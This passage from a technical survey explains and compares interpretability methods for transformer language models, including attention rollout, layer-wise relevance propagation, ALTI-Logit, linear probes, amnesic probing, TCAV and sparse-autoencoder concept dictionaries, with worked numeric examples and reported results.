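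Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained second models to imitate the first model's predictions with different attention. This worked, although the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. Wiegreffe and Pinter then fed each set of weights to a simpler network that sees every word in isolation. On long film reviews, this network reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights trained to differ.

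The original weights therefore pick out words useful for the task. This does not establish that the model relied on those words for a particular prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution about treating attention as the only faithful explanation. They also showed that some of the disputed models hardly needed attention. Setting all the weights equal lowered the F1 score only from 0.902 to 0.879 on the long reviews and from 0.964 to 0.960 on news articles. Attention may be harder to replace on tasks that depend on it more. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training procedure failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference between sentences.

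Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked why a developer who wants to know which input words mattered would use attention at all. Gradient, propagation and occlusion methods address that question directly and cover the whole path from the embeddings to the output, while an attention weight describes one step on that path. They also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on chosen words while still relying on them, which is strong evidence against assuming that attention weights show which words a model relies on.

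I find no good reply to this argument for transformers, where it is stronger than for the networks in the original dispute.

BERT-base has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, which gives 144 attention weights for every pair of tokens. These weights are never negative, so none of them can show that "not" lowered the score of "not good".

Attention-based explanations are still in use. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) defends them for a model that predicts which laws apply to a case. It supports this claim by removing the sentences with the highest attention weights and checking whether the prediction changes. This is a sensible check, but the evidence comes from sentence-level occlusion rather than from the weights themselves.

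### Rollout: multiplying attention across layers

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to account for mixing by tracing attention back to the input. Their method, attention rollout, starts from the matrix $A^{(l)}$ of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over heads. Each layer adds its output to the activation it received, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix $I$ to represent the part that stays in place. It then multiplies the layers together:

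$$\hat A^{(l)} = \tfrac12 A^{(l)} + \tfrac12 I \qquad\qquad R = \hat A^{(L)} \cdots \hat A^{(2)} \hat A^{(1)}$$

Entry $R_{ij}$ is the sum of the strengths of all paths from input token $j$ to position $i$ in the last layer, where a path's strength is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a two-layer decoder reads "not good". In both layers, the position of "good" puts weight 0.6 on "not" and 0.4 on itself, while "not" can attend only to itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, "good" has weight 0.3 on "not" and 0.7 on itself. Over two layers, "not" gets a share of $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$ and "good" gets $0.7^2 = 0.49$. With twelve such layers, "not" would get 98.6%, because decoder tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, so any share that reaches the first token stays there.

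Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout agreed with gradients and with the effect of blanking out tokens better than raw attention did. But rollout leaves out the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, so a token with a large weight counts heavily even if the vector it contributes is close to zero. It also leaves out the feed-forward blocks. Because it does not use the logits, its scores are the same whichever class one wants to explain.

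*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) makes the scores class-specific by combining relevance and gradients at each attention head and removing negative contributions. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) multiplies attention weights by the positive parts of their gradients, averages over heads and layers, and computes Shapley values from the result. In one of its three versions, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of their separate entries, so each token's Shapley value equals its own entry and the Shapley calculation leaves the entries unchanged.

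### Passing the logit backward

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) for image classifiers in 2015. LRP divides the logit among the numbers that produced it, then divides each share again, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. If every step preserves the total, the token scores sum to the logit. This step-by-step form of completeness is called conservation.

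In a linear layer, output $j$ is $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, with fixed weights $w_{ij}$ and a fixed bias $b_j$. Each input receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when large positive and negative contributions cancel. Because the bias also receives a share of the relevance, the token scores sum to the logit exactly only in a model without biases, as Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*.

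LRP passes relevance unchanged through a nonlinear function applied to a single number. In the earlier example of a function that levels off, $x$ therefore gets the full output of 1, as it does with Integrated Gradients, but LRP needs only one backward pass.

LRP can also score parts of a network. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used it to rank the attention heads of translation models and found that a few in each layer mattered far more than the rest. Heads with sharply concentrated attention usually ranked high, but the top head in the first layer, which pointed to the rarest words in a sentence, spread its attention widely. A separate pruning experiment supported the finding that few heads matter much, since removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads in an English–Russian model lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by only 0.15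 points.

### Who gets credit for a product

The linear rule works because the weights are fixed, so the output can be attributed to the inputs alone. An attention head multiplies an attention weight $a_{ij}$ by a value vector $v_j = x_j W_V$. The model computes both factors from the text, so the product can't be attributed to either one alone. Gradient × input attributes the whole product to each factor and so counts it twice, as it did with the −3 in the two-word model.

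*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake et al., 2022) showed that existing methods can badly violate conservation in transformers, and proposed treating some computed quantities as constants. Holding the attention weights constant turns attention into a linear layer and sends all the relevance through the value vectors. The method also holds the standard deviation in layer normalisation constant. Otherwise, gradient × input loses relevance there. Doubling an activation also doubles its standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same and the scores sum to zero.

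AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) instead gives each factor of a product half of the relevance. In the two-word model, $2g - 3ng$, "not" can be treated as an attention weight and "good" as the value it multiplies. The linear rule first divides the score of −1 into 2 for the term $2g$ and −3 for the product. Holding "not" constant then assigns the entire −3 to "good", while equal splitting assigns −1.5 to each word.

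| Treatment of the product | "not" | "good" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold "not" constant | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Split equally | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
| Hold "good" constant | −3 | +2 | −1 |

All three results are complete, so completeness is not a basis for choosing between them. Holding attention constant shows which content produced the logit, given where the model attended. Explaining why the model attended there also requires propagating relevance through the attention weights. In a real transformer, "not" would contribute content of its own and would rarely get exactly zero relevance, but holding attention constant would still omit its effect on where other tokens attend.

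Once an attention weight has relevance, AttnLRP must carry it back through the softmax. It uses gradient × input for this step. If $s_i$ is the raw attention score of token $i$ and $a_i$ the resulting weight, then

$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Big(R_{a_i} - a_i \sum_k R_{a_k}\Big)$$

AttnLRP then splits the relevance of each score equally between the two vectors whose product forms it, known as the query and the key.

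The softmax rule does not preserve total relevance. If two tokens have scores of 2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. When the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the scores receive 0.24 and 0, so about three quarters of the relevance is lost. Arras and colleagues report the justification that a softmax has a nonzero output even when all its inputs are zero, so part of the relevance belongs to something like a bias. More awkwardly, adding 10 to both scores changes their relevances to 1.43 and −1.19, even though the attention weights and the model's output stay the same.

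### Computing relevance with ordinary gradients

These rules seem to require special code for every layer, but Arras and colleagues prove that a modified form of gradient × input gives the same results. The idea is to rewrite a few operations so that their values stay the same and their gradients change. For equal splitting, one replaces the product $ab$ with

$$\tfrac12 ab + \big[\tfrac12 ab\big]_{\text{constant}}$$

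where the software treats the bracketed part as a fixed number when it computes gradients. The sum is still $ab$, but its gradient with respect to $a$ is now $b/2$. Multiplying by $a$ gives $ab/2$, which is half of the product. To hold attention constant, one simply marks the attention weights as fixed.

Earlier researchers had used this approach for LRP, and Arras and colleagues extended it to AttnLRP. Their version ran 1.83 to 1.98 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software on BERT-base and 1.54 to 1.61 times as fast on the decoder model Llama-3.2-1B. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies the same formulation to forecasting models. The proof also shows that LRP scores are gradient × input for a network that has the same output as the original but with selected parts held constant.

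### ALTI-Logit

A logit is a sum of contributions from the network's blocks, so ALTI-Logit (2023) calculates how much each attention block and feed-forward block added to the logit at the position of the prediction. It then divides each attention block's contribution among the activations that entered the block, holding the attention weights and the standard deviations constant.

Those activations are already mixtures of several tokens. To trace them to the input, ALTI-Logit multiplies matrices across layers, as rollout does, but its matrices record how much each transformed vector contributed to a block's output, which is a better measure than how much attention it received. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced this measure, called ALTI.

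ALTI-Logit does not divide the contributions of the feed-forward blocks any further. If $R_t$ is the score of token $t$ and $M_l$ the contribution of the feed-forward block in layer $l$, then, leaving biases aside,

$$\sum_t R_t + \sum_l M_l = \text{logit}$$

ALTI-Logit therefore does not attribute to any word what the feed-forward blocks added directly to the logit. This makes clear how much the method leaves unexplained, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants to explain the whole logit in terms of the input. The method needs two forward passes and no backward pass. Arras and colleagues adapted it to Llama models but not to BERT, because BERT applies layer normalisation at a different point and would have required a substantial redesign.

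### Word order and new architectures

Attention by itself ignores word order, so a transformer needs information about each token's position. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier methods discard this vector's relevance, so the token scores no longer sum to the logit. Their method, PA-LRP, treats the input as token-position pairs and uses the linear rule to divide relevance between the embedding and the position vector.

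Llama and many other current models instead rotate the query and key vectors in every layer by angles that depend on position. For these models, PA-LRP treats each rotation as an additional input and gives it half of the relevance that AttnLRP assigns to the rotated vectors. When Bakish and colleagues masked tokens in film reviews for a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, PA-LRP scored 6.52 on one error measure, compared with 7.63 for AttnLRP. On a much smaller Llama model, positional relevance alone had a lower error than the combination (3.92 against 4.92). The final score for each token adds up only the positive parts of its relevance, so it cannot show that a word counted against the output. Dropping the negative parts also breaks the conservation that motivated the method.

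LRP software usually needs new rules for each type of layer, which makes it harder to apply to new architectures. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) defines rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, from which most networks are built. Its method, DynamicLRP, works backward through the record of operations that deep-learning software keeps for computing gradients. This record sometimes lacks values that LRP needs. For example, the software does not store $a$ and $b$ when it computes $a+b$, because the gradient does not depend on them. When values are missing, DynamicLRP postpones the step, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can recompute the missing ones, and then completes the step.

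The rules covered 99.92% of 31,465 operations in 15 architectures, including speech models and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. This shows that the method runs on many architectures, but not that its scores are right. On a question-answering task, RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, selected answers from a text, and in 97.5% of cases the highest-scoring token lay inside the selected answer. That is weaker evidence than it seems, since a method that always returned a token from the selected answer would score 100%.

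The rules for basic operations also affect the results. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two terms. In the two-word model, the terms 2 and −3 then receive −0.4 and −0.6. If we split the product's relevance equally between the two words, "not" gets −0.3 and "good" gets −0.7. The scores still sum to −1, but "good" has changed sign again.

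### Comparison with leaving one token out

In a purely linear network, LRP gives exactly the occlusion scores, so it is an attractive substitute for removing one token at a time, which takes more computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this substitute works in transformers and identifies two sources of error.

One problem is that splitting products equally can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Suppose a network computes $x_1x_2x_3$ with values 2, 3 and 4, which equals 24. If it computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, equal splitting gives $x_3$ half of the total, and the scores are 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, they are 12, 6 and 6. Both networks give the same output on every input, and setting any factor to zero lowers that output by 24 in both. Sundararajan et al. had argued that an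 attribution method should give such networks the same scores, a requirement called implementation invariance. You et al. confirmed the problem in two small image classifiers that used attention without a softmax and computed the same function. The AttnLRP scores for the two versions had a correlation of only 0.79.

The other suspected source is the softmax rule, which relies on the gradient at the current attention scores. That gradient may poorly predict the large change that follows when a token is removed. To isolate this effect, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with the older approach of holding attention constant, which bypasses the softmax. They measured how well each method correlated with leave-one-out scores for BERT-base on film reviews.

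| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| LRP with attention held constant | 0.52 | 0.26 |

Holding attention constant helped considerably on short reviews but hardly at all on long ones. Most of the gain came from the middle and later layers. The improvement is somewhat surprising because, in the two-word model, holding "not" constant gives no credit to the word whose removal matters most. In BERT, the errors introduced by the softmax rule apparently outweigh the information lost by holding attention constant, at least on short texts.

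A method can correlate poorly with leave-one-out without being wrong, because removing single words understates the importance of words that duplicate each other. In the same experiments, You et al. also deleted words cumulatively, once from the most important down and once from the least important up, and measured the gap between the two outcomes. On long reviews, the gap was 3.14 for the leave-one-out ranking, 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for LRP with attention held constant. Both forms of LRP separated important from unimportant words better than the scores they were supposed to approximate. The best method also seems to vary between models, since AttnLRP did better on Llama 3 and ALTI-Logit did better on GPT-2 in a grammatical test by Arras et al.

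You et al. present the constant-attention version as a diagnosis rather than a repair. They suggest that future rules treat a larger part of the attention block as a single operation, so that the order of multiplication inside it no longer affects the scores, but they have not tested such a rule.

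## Concept explanations from a model's activations

Concept methods explain an output through directions in a layer's activations, such as a direction for negated praise like "not good". An analyst can start from a concept and look for its direction, but this requires labelled examples and finds only concepts the analyst thought of. Alternatively, an algorithm can find recurring directions without labels, but the analyst must then work out what they mean.

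### Probes and concept activation vectors

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from an activation $h$:

$$s(h) = w \cdot h + b$$

To train a probe, the analyst labels some texts, runs them through the frozen model, and fits the parameters $w$ and $b$ to one layer's activations so that texts with the concept score higher than texts without it. If the probe also works on new texts, the concept is decodable from that layer.

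In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used the weights of a linear classifier as part of an explanation. They trained the classifier to separate a model's activations on examples of a concept from its activations on random examples. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the concept's side. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. They tested the method on image classifiers, but the calculation is the same for text.

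A concept's direction can also be computed without training a classifier. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean activation of all the examples from the mean activation of the concept examples. On image models, this was on average 46 times as fast as training a support vector machine, the usual choice of classifier. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) proves that when there are equally many concept and non-concept examples, the result points in the same direction as the difference between the two group means. It also shows that the direction found by ridge regression, another common choice, approaches this one when the penalty on large weights is strong.

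### What an accurate probe measures

A probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe may have memorised which words go with which label. Researchers test for this with control tasks that give each word a random label, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains. If a probe also does well on the random labels, at least part of its accuracy comes from memorisation.

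A probe can also measure a mixture of concepts. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, proves that this cannot be detected from the probe's accuracy. Let $T$ be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ do the same for the food. One probe computes $T$ and another computes $T + 0.5N$. The second gives 1 or 1.5 to reviews that praise the service and 0 or 0.5 to the rest, so both probes separate the two groups perfectly. But rewriting a review so that it no longer praises the food changes only the second probe's output.

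This also happens with real probes. Klein trained many probes on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, using data in which the concept and the unwanted attribute agreed 90% of the time. On the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, some "service" probes were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy, but edits that changed only the opinion of the food moved their scores 54% to 83% of the way to the opposite service class, depending on the probe. Among equally accurate probes that distinguished surgeons from nurses, changing the gender in a biography moved the score by 9% to 42% of the gap between the occupations.

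Training on data in which the two attributes were uncorrelated removed most of the systematic effect. When such data is unavailable, Klein suggests choosing the probe that does best on examples that go against the correlation, such as female surgeons and male nurses. For the occupations, this lowered the average shift from 22% to 13% and barely reduced accuracy. The analyst still has to guess which unwanted attribute to check for.

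### Erasing a concept to test whether the model uses it

Even a probe that measures the right concept shows only that the information is present. The model may have computed it for an earlier layer, or it may be a by-product of something else. Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, studied arithmetic in language models and found that they could decode nearly every concept and that the concepts' directions overlapped substantially. They recommend reporting separately whether the output depends on what the probe found. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear method often recovered from Qwen3 14B which broader concept a given concept belongs to, but that the directions it used only weakly affected the words the model predicted.

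Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property by removing information about that property from its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, train a linear probe for the property and then remove the probe's direction from every activation. For a unit vector $w$, this means replacing each activation $h$ with $h - (w\cdot h)\,w$. They train a new probe on the result, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They then pass the altered activations to the model's word-prediction layer. If prediction accuracy falls, the model may have been using the property.

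Removing anything from an activation can harm the model's predictions, so the method needs two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrains the prediction layer. If accuracy does not recover after retraining, INLP must have removed something besides the property.

Elazar and colleagues applied this to the last layer of BERT. A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. Erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech labels, such as "plural noun", lowered word-prediction accuracy to 12.3%, while removing random directions lowered it to 56.5%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property reduced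 word-prediction accuracy.

The result for phrase boundaries has two caveats. The input included the word BERT was predicting, which is why accuracy was so high. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than the random control did. The experiment also covers only the last layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

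INLP can remove much more of an activation than necessary. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to erase the detailed part-of-speech labels, although an activation in BERT-base has only 768 numbers. They compared INLP with two methods that remove fewer directions, mean projection and LEACE. Both remove one direction per class. Mean projection uses the direction from the mean of the other classes to the mean of that class, while LEACE is proven to leave no linear information about the property.

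| Erasing detailed part-of-speech labels | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original experiment | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| INLP, repeated | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

Accuracy before erasure was 94.1%. In the repeated INLP experiment, random removal did more damage than removing the property, so the result is not evidence about whether BERT uses parts of speech. Mean projection and LEACE give better evidence that it does, and suggest that INLP greatly exaggerated how much. After any of these methods, the model may still use a nonlinear trace of the erased property, and erasing one property can partly remove a correlated one.

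### The TCAV score

Erasure shows what happens without a concept. Testing with CAVs (TCAV), the method that Kim and colleagues built on their vectors, estimates what a little more of the concept would do. Let $g$ be the part of the model that turns the activation $h(x)$ of an input $x$ into the logit for a class. The sensitivity of the logit to a concept with CAV $v$ is the gradient in the direction of $v$:

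$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0}\frac{g(h(x) + \epsilon v) - g(h(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla g(h(x)) \cdot v$$

The TCAV score is the share of inputs in the class for which $S(x)$ is positive. If the sensitivity to "humour" is positive for 80 of 100 positive reviews, the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that more of the concept would almost always raise the logit, and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent effect.

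The score ignores the size of the sensitivities, so a tiny effect on every input counts as much as a large one. This matters most just before the final matrix of a BERT classifier. The rest of the model is linear from there, so the gradient is the same for every text and the score can only be 0 or 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), which attacks concept-based explanations of image classifiers, also uses a version that averages the sensitivities instead of counting their signs.

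Even a random set of examples produces a CAV, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random sets as the non-concept examples. They accept the concept only if the resulting scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test helps exclude CAVs that arise by chance, but not those that consistently capture something other than the intended concept. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", pinstripes came first, probably because the example photographs showed people in suits.

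### Manipulating the score through the non-concept examples

People who use TCAV usually choose the concept examples carefully but pay little attention to the non-concept examples. Schnoor and colleagues (2025) show why this is risky. Suppose the gradient is $(1,-2)$ and the concept examples have a mean activation of $(3,1)$. If the non-concept examples average $(1,1)$, the difference of means gives a CAV of $(2,0)$ and a sensitivity of +2. If they average $(3,0)$, the CAV is $(0,1)$ and the sensitivity is −2. Changing only the non-concept examples therefore makes the concept appear to oppose the class instead of supporting it.

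Their attack exploits this dependence by assigning a sign to each class and then optimising the CAV so that as many sensitivities as possible have the opposite sign. On an image classifier, different choices of signs shifted the sensitivities of three classes and changed their TCAV scores. Schnoor and colleagues describe this as a worst case. The attack works directly on activations, so someone who wanted to deceive an auditor would presumably still have to find real inputs that produce them.

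An analyst can also cause a milder version of the problem by accident. Kim and colleagues' relative CAV, which replaces the random examples with examples of a related concept, is a partial remedy. For example, a CAV that separates praise for the acting from praise for the plot has a clearer meaning than one that separates it from arbitrary text. Readers need to know which comparison was used to interpret the score.

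### Replacing yes-or-no votes with probabilities

TCAV scores also vary because each CAV comes from a limited number of examples, $N$. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) shows that, for common types of CAV, the variance of the CAV falls in proportion to $1/N$. The TCAV score may not stabilize in the same way, because it counts only whether each input's sensitivity to the concept is positive. If the concept has no real effect on an input, the estimated sensitivity approaches zero as $N$ grows but remains equally likely to be positive or negative.

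Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the vote with a smooth function. For input $x_i$, let $\tau_i$ be the standard deviation of the sensitivity across CAVs trained on different samples. The score for a class with $m$ inputs is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number $\kappa$ sets how steeply it rises, and the original TCAV score is the limit as $\kappa$ goes to infinity. With $\kappa = 1$, sensitivities of +0.1 and −0.1 standard deviations count as 0.54 and 0.46 instead of 1 and 0. If the noise is Gaussian and positive and negative effects are equally plausible beforehand, each term is the probability that the concept's true effect on that input is positive.

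The other recommended value, $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, imitates the usual practice of dividing the examples into $s$ batches, training a CAV on each and averaging the TCAV scores. It gives the same average result with about a third less variance for a single input, and requires training only one CAV.

This reduces the instability but does not remove it. For a concept with no effect, the variance of a single vote falls from 1/4 to 1/12 with $\kappa = 1$. Increasing $N$ does not reduce it further, because $\tau_i$ shrinks along with the sensitivity. That is reasonable for a probability, but a borderline concept can still get quite different scores in two runs.

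In tests on bird photographs, with ten species and ten attributes, the smooth scores ranked concepts almost exactly as the old ones did, so their main benefit is a more accurate statement of uncertainty. The choice of examples had a larger effect, and scores could differ considerably depending on whether the CAV was computed by comparing all birds with and without an attribute, or by comparing birds within each species and then averaging. As with Klein's probes, a score can be stable and still describe the wrong direction.

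### Learning a dictionary of concepts

If nobody knows in advance which concepts matter, an algorithm can look for them. Poché and colleagues divide the work into four steps: split the model and collect activations, learn a set of directions from them, name the directions, and score their importance for the output.

Where the model is split determines which activations the concepts describe. Poché and colleagues recommend using the activation of the CLS token for a classifier and the activations of individual tokens for a text generator. Splitting at a late layer makes it easy to calculate each concept's contribution to the logit, but the concepts found there may be little more than the class labels.

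The learned set of directions is called a dictionary. It approximates each activation $a$ as a weighted sum of $K$ directions:

$$a \approx \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the direction of concept $k$ and is the same for all texts. The coefficient $u_k$ measures how much of the concept is present in this activation. Infinitely many dictionaries could fit the same data, so each method adds constraints.

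| Method | What the fit minimises | Coefficients $u_k$ | Directions $w_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | squared error | one equals 1, the rest 0 | cluster averages |
| PCA | squared error after subtracting the mean activation | any sign | at right angles |
| SVD | squared error, mean not subtracted | any sign | at right angles |
| ICA | statistical dependence between coefficients | any sign | need not be at right angles |
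| NMF | squared error | never negative | never negative |
| Semi-NMF | squared error | never negative | any sign |
| Vanilla SAE | squared error plus a penalty on the sum of coefficients | never negative, mostly zero | any sign, usually length one |
| JumpReLU SAE | squared error plus a penalty on the number of active concepts | zero below a learned threshold | any sign, usually length one |
| Top-k SAE | squared error | zero except the $k$ largest | any sign, usually length one |

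k-means puts each activation in a single cluster. It has no way to represent a review that praises the acting and also criticises the plot, unless that combination has a cluster of its own.

Principal component analysis (PCA) and singular value decomposition (SVD) reconstruct the activations with the smallest squared error possible for a given number of directions. However, they require the directions to be at right angles, and there is no reason to expect this of the concepts in a model. For example, "funny" and "well acted" may well have similar directions because both occur in praise. Independent component analysis (ICA) doesn't require right angles, but it assumes that the coefficients vary independently of each other, which is also a strong assumption for concepts that tend to occur together.

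Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) can only add concepts together, so they can't cancel each other out, and each has to resemble a part of the activations it helps rebuild. This tends to make them easier to interpret than PCA directions, whose coefficients can be negative, so the reader has to interpret both ends of each direction. However, NMF also requires the activations to be non-negative, which is rarely true inside a transformer. Semi-NMF allows negative values in the directions and activations but not in the coefficients, so it works on any layer.

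A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to do the same job. The standard, or vanilla, version computes

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = \sum_k u_k w_k + b$$

and minimises $\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\sum_k u_k$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty that drives most coefficients to zero. Without a fixed length for the directions, the network could evade the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

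Sparsity makes it practical to use more concepts than the activation has dimensions, which PCA cannot do. One reason to want more concepts is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Elhage and colleagues found this behaviour in a network trained on synthetic data.

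The vanilla penalty also makes the network systematically underestimate a concept's strength. For example, if an activation contains exactly 3 units of a single concept and $\lambda = 1$, the network minimises $(3-u)^2 + u$, and the best coefficient is 2.5. The JumpReLU version avoids this by penalising how many concepts are active, not how strong they are. It sets a coefficient to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

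The Top-k version needs no penalty because it keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. The limit is therefore the same for a comma as for a word full of meaning, which the Batch Top-k variant corrects by sharing the limit across a batch of tokens. All of these objectives reward accurate reconstruction with few active concepts, which does not guarantee better concepts than simpler methods produce.

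### How much each concept contributes

Suppose that the activation is $(3,1)$ and the dictionary contains $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (1,1)$. Then

$$(3,1) = 2 \times (1,0) + 1 \times (1,1)$$

so the coefficients are 2 and 1. If the rest of the model multiplies the activation by the output weights $(1,-2)$, the logit is $3 - 2 = 1$. The first concept contributes $2 \times 1 = +2$ and the second contributes $1 \times (1-2) = -1$. The contributions sum to the logit.

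For a model that is not linear after the split, one can use gradient × input with the coefficients as the input:

$$c_k = u_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u_k} = u_k\,\big(\nabla g \cdot w_k\big)$$

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a framework for evaluating concept explanations, uses this formula at the last layer, where it is exact if the remaining layer is linear. The expression in brackets is the sensitivity from TCAV. In the example, the sensitivities are +1 and −1, so TCAV would treat the two concepts as equal and opposite. Multiplying by the coefficients shows that the first concept contributed twice as much as the second.

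The contributions depend on the dictionary. With $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as the directions, the same activation has coefficients of 3 and 1, and the contributions are +3 and −2. A dictionary that contains $(3,1)$ itself needs only one concept, which contributes +1. All three dictionaries rebuild the activation exactly, satisfy the constraints of NMF and give contributions that sum to the logit. PCA could not return the first dictionary, because its directions are not at right angles. Training an SAE would favor directions that keep the coefficients small across the whole dataset, and a single activation is not enough to determine which directions those are.

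An imperfect dictionary can also change the model's output even when its reconstruction error is small. If it contains only $(1,0)$, it rebuilds $(3,1)$ as $(3,0)$, which preserves 90% of the activation's squared length but changes the logit from 1 to 3. Squared error treats all directions alike, so a dictionary can discard a small component on which the output strongly depends. Checking the model's output on the rebuilt activations, as well as the reconstruction error, can reveal this problem.

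### COCKATIEL, from concepts back to words

*COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) combines these steps into a complete method for text classifiers and applies it to RoBERTa models that classify film and beer reviews.

Their dictionary method, NMF, requires activations with no negative values. The standard RoBERTa classifier has no layer that guarantees this at the point they chose, so they added a ReLU inside the classification head. Explaining an existing classifier this way would require either modifying it first or replacing NMF with Semi-NMF.

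COCKATIEL explains one class at a time. It takes the texts that the model assigns to the class and cuts them into excerpts, usually sentences of at least six words, since single words seldom express a whole idea. The activations of $n$ excerpts form a matrix $A$ with one row per excerpt. NMF then solves

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0}\; \tfrac12\,\|A - U W^\top\|^2$$

where each column of $W$ is a concept and each row of $U$ holds the coefficients of one excerpt. Jourdan and colleagues used 10 or 20 concepts.

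To rank the concepts, the method multiplies their coefficients by random masks, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the model. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, which includes its interactions with other concepts. In the example with contributions of +2 and −1, independent masks of equal variance give indices of 0.8 and 0.2. The indices are proportional to the squares of the contributions, so, like Sobol scores for words, they don't show whether a contribution is positive or negative.

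The last step uses occlusion to connect each concept to words. It removes a word or clause from a sentence, computes the new activation and solves for the concept's coefficient again. If $u_k(x)$ is the coefficient for sentence $x$, the score of word $j$ is

$$\phi_{kj} = u_k(x) - u_k(x \text{ without } j)$$

The target is the concept's coefficient instead of the logit. Each concept can therefore have its own set of highlighted words in the same sentence, which is more informative than a single set for the class. Occlusion still handles redundant words poorly.

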